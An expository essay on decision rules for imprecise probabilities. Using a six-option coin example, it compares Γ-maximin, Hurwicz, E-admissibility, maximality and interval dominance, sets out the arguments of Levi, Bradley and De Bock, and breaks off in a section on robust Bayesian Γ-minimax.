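# Decision rules for imprecise credences: maximality, E-admissibility, Γ-maximin and interval dominance

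## What do the rules say, and what does each one choose?

Standard decision theory represents an agent's beliefs by one probability function and the agent's goals by one utility function. The agent should then choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Some philosophers, statisticians and economists think that evidence is often too thin to justify a single probability function. In such cases, they represent the agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions and call those beliefs imprecise credences ("credence" is the philosopher's word for degree of belief).

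When credences are imprecise, each probability function in the set gives an option its own expected utility, so the option has a range of expected utilities. If the options' ranges overlap, an agent can't simply choose the highest. Since about 1950, theorists have proposed several replacement rules, mainly Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, the Hurwicz rule, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance.

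Troffaes (2018) compares most of these rules on one coin toss in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, which first appeared in 2007. The agent knows only that the coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent has six options, with payoffs in units of utility, and the choice doesn't affect how the coin lands.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at p | Lowest | Highest |
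| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 |

An agent who knew p would maximize expected utility by choosing option 2 when p is below 0.4, option 3 when p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when p is above 2/3. (4 − 4p equals 2 + p at p = 0.4, and 2 + p equals 4p at p = 2/3.) Both thresholds fall inside the range that the agent considers possible, so the right choice depends on the value of p, which the agent doesn't know.

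If we pick a single probability of heads, p, from the range, the best option depends on which one we pick. At the midpoint, 0.49, option 3 wins comfortably, but if the chance of heads is 0.28, option 3 is worth 2.28 and option 2 is worth 2.88. Troffaes objects that any particular p would be arbitrary, and that the recommendation is not robust to a change of p. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes, makes the related complaint that forcing people to name a figure does not give them a reason for it.

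### Credal sets and their expectations

A credal set is the set of probability functions that represents the agent's beliefs. Here it contains one function for each p from 0.28 to 0.70. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members disagree, though each has precise probabilities and a firm view about the best option.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two ways to end up with such a set. An agent may have a definite probability for heads but be unable to say what it is, for example because they ran out of time to think. Or the agent may know what they believe and decline to rule out any p in the range. The rules below are for the second agent. The first still ought to maximise expected utility by the hidden probability, and the set only represents their ignorance of it.

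E_p(f) is the expected utility of option f when the chance of heads is p. The lower expectation of f, L(f), is the smallest value of E_p(f) across the credal set, and the upper expectation, U(f), is the largest. Because E_p(f) is linear in p, both extremes occur at the ends of the range of p, so filling the last two columns of the table takes only two multiplications per option. With more states and a more complicated credal set, the calculation becomes a linear program.

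Option g dominates option f, in the ordinary state-by-state sense, if g pays at least as much as f in every state and more in at least one. Checking this requires no probabilities. No sensible agent chooses a dominated option, so Troffaes removes all of them before applying any rule. None of the six options in the coin example is dominated, because each pays more than each of the others on at least one side of the coin.

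*How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley 2015) shows why that preliminary step matters, using a coin of wholly unknown bias. Bet a pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Bet b pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. Bet a dominates b, but the two have the same expected utility if the coin always lands heads or never does. Both also have a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1. A rule that uses only lower and upper expectations therefore cannot distinguish them, and a rule that permits any option that is best, or tied for best, at some p permits b.

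### Rules that give each option a score

The most cautious rule ranks options by their lower expectations. It is Γ-maximin, Γ being the statisticians' name for the set of prior probability functions:

choose the f with the highest L(f).

In the coin example, option 5 has the highest lower expectation, 2.35, so Γ-maximin selects it. Troffaes cites James Berger's textbook on statistical decision theory and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who gave the rule its best-known axioms in 1989. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) call the rule minimax and describe it as perhaps the best-studied and most commonly used criterion for sets of probabilities.

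Troffaes suggests picturing a game against nature, in which nature picks the p from the credal set that minimises the agent's expected gain. Nature would pick 0.28 against option 1 and 0.70 against option 2. Because p can vary by option, Γ-maximin differs from maximising expected utility with a single pessimistic p, and it can select option 5 even though 5 does not have the highest expected utility at any p. When the agent knows nothing about the states, an option's lower expectation is its worst payoff, and the rule reduces to the older maximin rule of the statistician Abraham Wald.

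Γ-maximax is the optimist's version:

choose the f with the highest U(f).

This gives option 2, whose upper expectation is 2.88. The rule has had few defenders; Troffaes cites J. K. Satia and Roy Lave, who worked on decision processes with uncertain probabilities.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in February 1951. As M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, he had in mind situations with no probabilities at all, and he scored each option by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. Later writers put lower and upper expectations in their place:

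choose the f with the highest αL(f) + (1 − α)U(f), where α is between 0 and 1.

This rule is Γ-maximin when α is 1 and Γ-maximax when α is 0. Option 2 scores 2.88 − 1.68α, option 3 scores 2.70 − 0.42α, and option 5 scores 2.35 whatever α is. Option 2 therefore scores highest when α is below 1/7, option 3 when α is between 1/7 and 5/6, and option 5 when α is above 5/6, with ties at the two boundaries.

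The Hurwicz rule never chooses option 1. Its lower and upper expectations are each 0.08 below those of option 2, so its Hurwicz score is 0.08 lower at every α. Yet if p is 0.70, option 1 has an expected value of 2.80 and option 2 has 1.20. The Hurwicz score doesn't reflect this because it uses only the two ends of each option's range and ignores which p produces them.

Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, a review of a neighbouring theory of uncertainty, calls α the pessimism index and reports two ways to obtain its value. Thomas Strat read α as the agent's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out unfavourably, so option 5 becomes a best choice only when the agent is at least 5/6 sure that it will. Jean-Yves Jaffray instead looked for the lottery between 0 and 1 that the agent finds as good as something known only to be worth at least 0 and at most 1.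 The chance of getting 0 in that lottery is α. Jaffray allowed this chance to vary with the worst and best possible values, and the Hurwicz rule is the special case in which it stays the same.

Hurwicz had an argument for ignoring everything between the worst case and the best, which he later refined with Kenneth Arrow, and M-Phi gives a short version. Suppose there are three states and the agent has no idea which is actual. Compare an option that pays (0, 0, 10) with one that pays (10, 10, 0). Each option pays the same in the first two states, so merging those states should make no difference, and the comparison becomes (0, 10) against (10, 0). These differ only in the labels on the states, so the agent should be indifferent. Relabelling again makes (10, 10, 0) as good as (0, 10, 10), so (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good. The middle payoff in (0, x, 10) therefore makes no difference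 for any x between 0 and 10, since the option pays at least as much as (0, 0, 10) in every state and no more than (0, 10, 10).

The option (0, 10, 10) dominates (0, 0, 10) in the ordinary sense, so adding the requirement that a dominating option is strictly better to the proof's assumptions produces a contradiction, as M-Phi points out. Bradley's two coin bets show the same weakness in the version with expectations. The proof also requires complete ignorance, because relabelling the states is harmless only if the agent has no information that favours one over another. Someone who knows that p is at most 0.70 already has some information about heads and tails, so the proof supports Hurwicz's original rule much better than the rule for credal sets.

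### Rules that return a set of options

Each of the remaining three rules picks out the options on the menu that the agent may choose, often more than one, without scoring any option.

E-admissibility allows an option if it has the highest expected utility, ties included, under at least one probability function in the credal set:

allow f if there is a p in the set such that, for every option g, E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g).

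Troffaes traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good and to Levi. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1992) is a reprint of a paper that began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. Levi named the rule and made it a requirement of rationality. He reasons that an agent who has not ruled out a probability function has not ruled out the option that is best under it. If an option is not best under any of the remaining functions, the agent's beliefs give no reason to choose it over all its rivals.

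In the coin example, options 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible because each has the highest expected utility at some p between 0.28 and 0.70. Option 6 would have the highest expected utility if p were above 0.75, but the agent has ruled that out. Options 4 and 5 do not have the highest expected utility at any p from 0 to 1.

Maximality compares options in pairs. An option fails if some single other option has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set:

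reject f if there is an option g such that E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in the set.

The condition on g is equivalent to L(g − f) > 0, where g − f is the option that pays the difference between the two in each state. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is the standard treatment of imprecise probabilities in statistics, interprets this as a willingness to pay something to have g instead of f. According to Levi, Walley took the word "maximal" from the economist Amartya Sen, who had used it in social choice theory.

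Maximality rejects option 4, because option 5 is worth 2.35 and option 4 is never worth more than 2.30. It also rejects option 6. Options 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain.

Option 5 survives because each rival has lower expected utility than it somewhere in the credal set. Option 1 beats it only when p is above 0.5875, option 2 only when p is below 0.4125, and option 3 only when p is above 0.35. But at every p, at least one of these rivals beats option 5. The gap is smallest at p = 0.4, where options 2 and 3 are both worth 2.40 and option 5 is worth 2.35. An agent who takes option 5 can therefore be certain that another option has expected utility at least 0.05 higher, yet be unable to say which option it is.

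E-admissibility and maximality differ, as Bradley notes, in the order of "there is" and "for every". An option is E-admissible if there is one p at which it does at least as well as every rival. It is maximal if, for every rival, there is some p at which it does at least as well as that rival, and the p may differ from one rival to the next. In terms of the committee, a single member has to rank an E-admissible option first, but a maximal option can rely on different members for the comparisons with different rivals. With only two options, each has a single rival, so the two rules agree apart from ties.

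Each rule is the only one that satisfies a certain list of conditions, so neither is merely ad hoc. De Bock (2020) gives both lists in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, which treats each rule as a choice function, meaning a function that takes any menu of options and returns the permitted options.

Interval dominance, which Denœux also lists as strong dominance, is the most permissive of the three. It compares whole ranges:

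reject f if there is an option g such that L(g) > U(f).

Bradley connects interval dominance with a principle that the philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed in 1983. In the strict form that Bradley states first, an option is allowed only if its lower expectation is at least as high as the upper expectation of every option. In the coin example, that requires a lower expectation of at least 2.88, but the highest is option 5's 2.35, so no option is allowed. Because the strict form so often forbids everything, the usual version forbids only options whose whole range of expectations lies below some other option's range. Only option 4, with an upper expectation of 2.30, falls below option 5's range, so interval dominance allows the other five.

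That includes option 6, which maximality rejects. The expected utility of option 1 ranges from 1.12 to 2.80 and that of option 6 from 0.932 to 2.78, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. But both options pay off on heads, so their expected utilities rise and fall together. At any given p, option 1 is ahead by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is 0.188 when p is 0.28 and still 0.02 when p is 0.70. Option 6 comes out ahead only if it is evaluated at a higher p than option 1, as if the agent were betting on two different coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a list of ranges leaves out relations that hold under every function in the credal set, and that those relations can matter for decisions. Here the omission seems to be a plain defect, because option 1 is the better bet at every p in this range and the agent can know this.

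| Rule | Options it selects or allows |
| --- | --- |
| Γ-maximin | 5 |
| Γ-maximax | 2 |
| Hurwicz, α below 1/7 | 2 |
| Hurwicz, α between 1/7 and 5/6 | 3 |
| Hurwicz, α above 5/6 | 5 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

Each of the last two lists contains the one above it, and this is true for any menu, not just the coin example. In the coin example, the Γ-maximin choice is on the maximality list but not on the E-admissibility list.

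The rules also react differently to new information. If the agent learns that p is between 0.45 and 0.55, option 3 is worth at least 2.45 and every other option is worth at most 2.35, so every rule selects option 3. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance already allowed option 3, and they now drop the other options they had allowed. Troffaes considers it an advantage of these three rules that a smaller credal set never adds an option to the list. Γ-maximin switches from option 5 to option 3, which it had previously rejected. If the agent instead starts with no information about p, maximality and interval dominance allow all six options, E-admissibility allows options 1, 2, 3 and 6, and Γ-maximin still selects only option 5.

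## Should options be judged two at a time or all together?

In the coin example, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allowed successively longer lists of options. Troffaes proves that on every menu each of these lists contains the one before it, and he shows which lists contain the Γ-maximax and Γ-maximin choices. Let p be any probability function in the credal set, and let "g beats f at p" mean that g has the higher expected utility under p. The proof assumes a finite menu and a closed credal set, one that includes its own boundary, so that every option reaches its lower and upper expectations somewhere in the set.

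- Every Γ-maximax choice is E-admissible. Suppose f has the highest upper expectation, and take a p at which f reaches it. Any rival g is worth at most U(g) there, and U(g) is no more than U(f). So f is best at that p.
- Every E-admissible option is maximal. If f is best at some p, then no g beats f at that p, so no g beats f at every p.
- Every maximal option survives interval dominance. Suppose interval dominance rejects f because L(g) > U(f). At every p, g is worth at least L(g) and f at most U(f), so g beats f everywhere and maximality rejects f too.
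- Every Γ-maximin choice is maximal. Suppose g beats f at every p, and take the p at which g is worth least. There f is worth less than L(g), so L(f) < L(g), and Γ-maximin does not choose f.

Hurwicz choices are also maximal. If g beats f at every p, the last step gives L(g) > L(f), and the same reasoning at the p where f is worth most gives U(g) > U(f). Both ends of f's range are then lower than g's, so f has the lower Hurwicz score at every α. But neither Γ-maximin nor the Hurwicz rule always picks an E-admissible option, as option 5 in the coin example shows.

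The definitions also explain why shrinking the credal set never adds to the options that the three permissive rules allow. Under E-admissibility, an option that is best at some p in the smaller set was already best at that p in the larger one. Under maximality, an option that a rival beats throughout the larger set still loses to that rival throughout the smaller one. Under interval dominance, two ranges that do not overlap cannot start to overlap by narrowing. Shrinking the set can add an option under Γ-maximin, because removing the p at which a rejected option does worst can make that option rank first, as happened to option 3 in the coin example.

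Interval dominance permits every option that maximality permits, plus options like option 6, which some single rival beats at every p. The serious dispute is therefore between maximality and E-admissibility.

### When the two rules agree

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. Walley showed that they also agree on larger menus if every mixture of the options is available and the credal set is closed and convex (a convex set contains every weighted average of its members).

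A game against nature shows why. Nature picks p, the agent picks a mixture of options, and the agent gains the amount by which the mixture beats f at p. If f is best at no p, an agent who learns p before choosing can always gain something. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, an agent who chooses first can guarantee the same minimum gain with a suitable mixture. That mixture beats f at every p, so maximality rejects f once the mixture is available.

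In the coin example, let f be option 5. Nature's best choice is p = 0.4, which limits the agent's gain to 0.05. The agent can guarantee this gain by choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8. The expected utility of this mixture is 0.2(4 − 4p) + 0.8(2 + p), which equals 2.40 at every p, compared with 2.35 for option 5.

Troffaes thinks this is a reason to doubt that option 5 should count as optimal. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option in this way. At the p where that option is best, no option in the mixture is worth more, so their average can't be either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove Walley's result again and add that the winning mixture needs only E-admissible options, as with options 2 and 3 here.

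### Levi's two versions of one choice

A familiar test of rationality is whether an agent avoids collections of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish, Levi and their colleagues show that E-admissibility, maximality and Γ-maximin all pass this test, so it can't decide between them. Each rule requires the agent to take a bet rather than decline it only if the bet has positive expected utility at every p. A sum of such bets also has positive expected utility at every p, so it can't lose in every state.

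Levi argues against maximality with two versions of a choice between two gambles and a sure payoff of 0. The agent has no idea which of two states obtains, so the probability x of state 1 can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Version 1, state 1 | Version 1, state 2 | Version 2, state 1 | Version 2, state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble A | 55 | −45 | 45 | −55 |
| Gamble B | −45 | 55 | −55 | 45 |
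| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In version 1 the gambles are worth 100x − 45 and 55 − 100x. These add up to 10 whatever x is, so at least one gamble is always worth 5 or more, and the sure 0 is never best. In version 2 they add up to −10, and the sure 0 is best when x is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore rejects the sure 0 in version 1 and allows it in version 2. Maximality allows all three options in both versions, because each gamble beats the sure 0 at some values of x and loses to it at others.

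Levi objects that maximality ignores information about how much the options are worth. He starts from the pairwise preferences on which every x agrees (there are none in either version) and considers every complete ranking consistent with them. The options that come top of at least one such ranking are exactly the maximal ones. But in version 1 some of these rankings put the sure 0 first, and no value of x produces such a ranking. E-admissibility counts only the rankings that some x produces. Levi argues that we shouldn't treat an option as permissible when we have ruled out every probability that would make it best, just as we shouldn't judge a proposition true when we have ruled it out.

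Walley discusses a case like version 1 and, as Levi reports, thinks it reasonable to assume that the agent can also choose any mixture of the options. With the mixtures available, the two rules agree about Levi's cases. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the gambles is worth 5 at every x in version 1 and −5 in version 2, so maximality too would reject the sure 0 in version 1 and allow it in version 2. Levi answers that menus that include every mixture are the exception. If all mixtures were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options, and the theory that infers people's preferences from such choices would lose its basis.

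Levi may underrate how easy it is to mix options, since anyone with a die can do it if they will abide by the roll. But I don't think mixtures can settle the matter either way. Maximality itself rejects the sure 0 when the mixture is available, and when it isn't, an agent who takes the sure 0 has not passed up any single option known to be better. The case for E-admissibility has to rest on Levi's own argument that, under every probability the agent has left open, some other available option has higher expected utility than the sure 0.

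### Union consistency and Sen's other conditions

Bradley uses almost the same example to argue for maximality. A coin has an unknown bias. One bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, another does the reverse, and the agent can also decline both. Under E-admissibility, the agent may decline either bet when it is offered alone, but must take one when both are offered. This breaks union consistency, the condition that an option allowed from each of several menus is allowed from the combined menu. Bradley thinks that if you would choose steak over fish and over chicken, steak should still be a reasonable choice when all three are available.

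Levi is aware of the violation and thinks it makes sense for an agent with indeterminate probabilities. In his view, an agent who allows an option finds it best under one permissible probability, without having to find it best under the others. In version 1 of his example, the sure 0 is better than gamble A for values of x up to 0.45 and better than gamble B for values from 0.55 up, so there is no value at which it is better than both.

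Union consistency is one of several conditions on choice that Sen studied. Another, contraction consistency, requires that an option allowed from a menu also be allowed from any smaller menu drawn from it that still contains the option. A third, Sen's property beta, which Bradley calls "all-or-nothing", requires that if two options are both allowed from a menu, any larger menu that includes the first must allow both or neither.

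| Rule | Contraction consistency | Union consistency | All-or-nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, Hurwicz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interval dominance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximality | Yes | Yes | No |
| E-admissibility | Yes | No | No |

The coin example shows how the three permissive rules violate all-or-nothing. If the menu contains only options 3 and 4, all three rules allow both, because option 4 is slightly ahead at p = 0.28 (2.30 against 2.28). Adding option 5 eliminates option 4 and leaves option 3. Bradley doesn't count this as a flaw, since the condition makes sense only when a single scale measures how good the options are. In an example he borrows from the economist Robert Sugden, a fast car may beat a more manoeuvrable one head-to-head but lose to it when other cars are on the track.

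Maximality also fails to give an ordering of these three options. It allows either option from the pair 5 and 3, and either from the pair 3 and 4, yet option 5 beats option 4 at every p. So "both allowed" can't mean "equally good", because then options 5 and 4 would be equally good too. Levi grants that maximality departs from an ordering less drastically than E-admissibility does, and he considers this neither a virtue nor a vice.

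Union consistency seems to give only a limited reason to reject E-admissibility. Together with contraction consistency, it implies that an option is allowed from a menu exactly when it would be allowed against each rival on its own, which anyone who thinks options should be judged all together already denies. The steak example gives union consistency some independent appeal, but for imprecise credences the condition comes close to assuming that options should be judged two at a time.

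Bradley treats maximality as a way to rule out bad options, and doesn't claim that every option it leaves is reasonable. If his bet on ten heads in a row also pays a penny for certain, the bet on a single toss no longer dominates it. Maximality then allows the ten-toss bet, because it is better if the coin never lands heads. Bradley would like to exclude this bet, but E-admissibility also allows it, for the same reason.

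### The axioms behind each rule

On De Bock's interpretation, an agent who rejects an option is convinced that something else on the menu is better, by enough that the agent would pay a small price to switch. The agent need not know which option that is.

Both rules satisfy a common set of axioms, which De Bock calls Archimedean. Roughly, adding the same payoffs to every option on the menu makes no difference, and a sure gain is worth having. If two gambles are worth having, so is any combination of them with positive weights. And if a gamble is worth having, it is still worth having after a sufficiently small fee. One further axiom then singles out each rule:

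- Maximality is the only such rule that is binary: it allows an option from a menu exactly when it allows that option against each rival separately.
- E-admissibility is the only such rule that is mixing: if the agent is convinced that a set of gambles, enlarged by some of their mixtures, contains something worth having, then the agent must also be convinced that the original set does.

In the coin example, the 20/80 mixture of options 2 and 3 is better than option 5 at every p. An agent who accepts the mixing axiom must conclude that option 2 or option 3 is better than option 5, and reject option 5 without knowing which of them beats it. The binary axiom forbids this, because it lets the agent reject an option only if a particular rival would beat it in a two-way choice. I find the mixing axiom plausible here, since at each p an average can exceed 2.35 only if one of the averaged values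 does. But a defender of maximality can accept this arithmetic and still hold that an agent needs a particular better option before rejecting any option.

De Bock proves that a rule satisfying the Archimedean, binary and mixing axioms must maximise expected utility with a single probability function. So an agent with imprecise credences can't use a rule that satisfies all three. He also proves that maximality and E-admissibility agree on every finite menu only when the credal set contains a single function.

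Judgments that one matter is irrelevant to another may provide another argument for the mixing axiom, and hence for E-admissibility. Teddy Seidenfeld proposed a notion of irrelevance in an example meant to criticise methods based on pairwise preference. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* finds that judgments of irrelevance in this sense have very strong consequences, which might support such an argument.

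### Which members of the credal set matter?

Because expected utility is linear in p, an agent who applies maximality to the coin example need only compare the options at p = 0.28 and p = 0.70. More generally, for a closed convex set of probabilities, the agent need only check the extreme points, which are the members that are not averages of other members.

E-admissibility also depends on the values between the credal set's extremes. Suppose the agent consults two experts, who put p at 0.28 and 0.70, and includes only those two values in the credal set. Option 2 is best at 0.28 and option 1 at 0.70, so option 3 is no longer E-admissible. Maximality still allows options 1, 2, 3 and 5. Allowing mixtures does not make the two rules agree here, because no mixture of the other options beats option 3 at both values.

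An agent who uses E-admissibility therefore has to decide whether values between the experts' opinions belong in the credal set. Levi requires credal sets to be convex, which would include those values and make option 3 permissible again. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) drop this requirement in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* and consider it a strength of their method that it can produce non-convex sets.

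Such sets can represent ordinary beliefs. De Bock mentions someone who believes a coin is unfair, so that p can be anything except 0.5. Suppose this person can bet at even odds on heads, bet at even odds on tails, or do nothing. At every p other than 0.5, one of the bets has positive expected utility, so E-admissibility rejects doing nothing. If we put 0.5 back into the set, E-admissibility allows all three options. Maximality allows all three either way, so it does not distinguish believing the coin is unfair from having no opinion about it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, find that choices made using E-admissibility can distinguish any two different sets of probabilities.

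Schervish and colleagues show that the difference can remain even when the credal set is convex and all mixtures are available, if the set is not closed. Their example has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, where p₁ is at most 1/3. Within that limit, the credal set contains every probability function with p₂ < 2p₁, and those with p₂ = 2p₁ if p₁ is above 0.2.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
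| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| Third option | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁ |

The third option could tie for best only where p₂ = 2p₁ and p₁ is at most 0.2, which is exactly the part of the boundary that the set leaves out, so this option is not E-admissible. It is still permissible under maximality, because no mixture of the other two options beats it throughout the set. Any mixture that includes the bet on state 1 does worse than the third option close to the missing part of the boundary, and the constant option only ties with it on the part that remains. Adding the single probability function (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set makes the third option E-admissible but doesn't change which options are permissible under maximality, on this menu or any other.

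Γ-maximin is even less sensitive. Suppose p is above 0.4 and at most 0.75, and the options are a bet that pays 1 on heads and a guaranteed 0.4. The bet is better at every p in the set, but both options have a lower expectation of 0.4, so Γ-maximin allows either. This is why the nesting theorem requires a closed set. These examples depend on ties and missing boundary points, so they should rarely affect a practical decision, but they show that Walley's result needs its assumptions about the credal set as well as those about mixtures.

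### A rule in between, and the cost of computing each

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a compromise. As under maximality, an option must do at least as well as each rival at some value of p, but the values used for different rivals must all lie within a chosen distance of one another. A distance of zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough distance gives maximality. If the credal set is a committee of experts, the chosen distance limits how much the experts who jointly support an option can disagree.

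In the coin example, option 5 does at least as well as option 2 only if p is at least 0.4125, and at least as well as option 3 only if p is at most 0.35. The compromise therefore allows option 5 once the chances of heads used in the two comparisons may differ by 0.0625. It allows the sure 0 in Levi's version 1 once they may differ by 0.10. The rule thus measures how far a maximal option is from being E-admissible, but the agent still has to decide how large a distance to allow.

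By Troffaes's count, interval dominance requires 2n lower or upper expectations for n options, maximality requires n² − n, and E-admissibility requires n linear programs, each with n additional constraints. *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) gives 2n − 1 for interval dominance, because the Γ-maximin choice is never rejected and needs no second check. Maximality and E-admissibility reject every option that interval dominance rejects, so an agent can run interval dominance first and apply the more computationally demanding rule only to the remaining options.

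## Is it worse to give up independence or a complete ranking?

An agent who maximises expected utility with one probability function satisfies two axioms, ordering and independence. Ordering means that the agent can rank all options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and that the ranking does not depend on what else is on offer. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent chooses. Each rule for imprecise credences gives up at least one of these axioms.

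| Rule | Ordering | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, Hurwicz | Yes | No |
| Maximality, E-admissibility | No | Yes |
| Interval dominance | No | No |

In a 2007 tutorial, *Decision Theories for Some IPs* (IP stands for imprecise probability), Seidenfeld arranges three of the rules by how far they relax the ordering requirement. Γ-maximin keeps it, maximality relaxes it, and E-admissibility relaxes it further.

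Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy independence because they compare options only at the same p. If an agent mixes f and g equally with the same third option, the difference between their expected utilities halves at every p but keeps its sign. Γ-maximin can violate independence because it compares f at its worst p with g at its worst p, and mixing can change which p is worst.

Bradley gives an example with a fair die and a coin of completely unknown bias. The agent chooses c or d, then rolls the die and tosses the coin. If the die lands odd, c pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, while d pays 2 on heads and 8 on tails. If the die lands even, the agent gets nothing on heads and 6 on tails, whichever option they chose.

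| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| d alone | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| c with the die | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| d with the die | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Bradley prints 4 instead of 7, but the result is the same. Γ-maximin selects d when the choice is just between c and d, and c when the die is involved. If the die lands even, the payment comes on tails, where c pays nothing, so it hedges c but not d. Bradley objects that the choice only matters if the die lands odd, so the agent should choose whichever option is better in that case.

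The Hurwicz rule also switches from d to c if α is above 1/2, and from c to d if α is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the options tie both times, but there are examples with three states where the rule switches at that value too.

Interval dominance violates independence in the coin example from the first section, where it rejects option 4 because of option 5. If we mix each of them half and half with option 1, the mixture containing option 5 is worth 1.175 + 2p, which falls to 1.735 when p is 0.28. The mixture containing option 4 is worth 1.5 + 0.75p, which reaches 2.025 when p is 0.70. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance allows both mixtures, although the one containing option 5 is better at every p in the set.

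### The case for Γ-maximin

The best reason to give up independence is that hedging seems valuable. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and can bet on heads or on tails, with a prize of 10 either way. Each bet has a lower expectation of 0. But an agent who tosses a second, fair coin to decide which bet to take has an expected utility of 5 whatever the bias. According to independence, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each of them. Anyone who prefers the mixture because its chances are known has to reject the axiom.

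Many people seem to care whether chances are known. In a version of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 others that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 10.

| Bet | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Black | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 6.67 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 to 10 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 |

People commonly prefer a bet on black to one on red, and a bet on red or yellow to one on black or yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that no single probability function fits both choices, since the first requires black to be more probable than red and the second requires the opposite. The pair also violates independence, because mixing each of the first two bets equally with a bet on yellow gives half-sized bets on black or yellow and on red or yellow.

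Γ-maximin requires both of the common choices. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit them but also permit the opposite choices, so these rules can't explain why people tend to make the common ones.

In a survey of this literature, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe aversion to unknown chances as ubiquitous. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people are misapplying a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged it, to experiments where nobody can rig the bet. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects, across countries and age groups, are making this mistake, and notes that some experiments try to control for it. Even if Siniscalchi is right about the psychology, the fact that many people avoid unknown chances is only weak evidence that doing so is rational.

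Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms from 1989 make a better argument, because they show how little of independence an agent has to give up. They keep ordering, together with standard conditions such as continuity and respect for dominance, and replace independence with two weaker axioms:

- Certainty independence: mixing two options with a third does not change the choice between them if the third option pays the same in every state.
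- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies their full list of axioms exactly when the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility across some closed convex set of probability functions. One of the axioms, certainty independence, covers only mixtures with a constant payoff. A constant payoff can't hedge anything, so mixing with one shrinks and shifts every option's range of expected utilities in the same way. In Bradley's example, the third option pays either 0 or 6, so it isn't constant and certainty independence doesn't apply.

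The Hurwicz rule also satisfies certainty independence, but it violates uncertainty aversion whenever α is below 1. Suppose the agent knows nothing about which of three states is actual. The options (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) both score 10(1 − α), but their equal mixture, (0, 5, 5), scores 5(1 − α).

The theorem's axioms don't show that someone who already has a credal set should rank options by their lower expectations over that set, as Γ-maximin does. The theorem constructs a set of probability functions to fit the agent's preferences, and that set need not represent what the agent believes. Nehring's *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) cites Siniscalchi's result that a Hurwicz agent with a larger set can often make the same choices as a Γ-maximin agent with a smaller one.

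### How robust Bayesians use the rule

Robust Bayesian statisticians give Γ-maximin a more modest role. They call it Γ-minimax, since they usually count losses and minimise the largest expected loss. James Berger's 1985 textbook is the standard early treatment. The statistician starts with a prior they find reasonable, π₀, and asks what would happen if it were somewhat wrong. A popular way to do this is the ε-contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

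(1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where ε is the weight given to possible error and q is any distribution in a chosen class, sometimes all of them.

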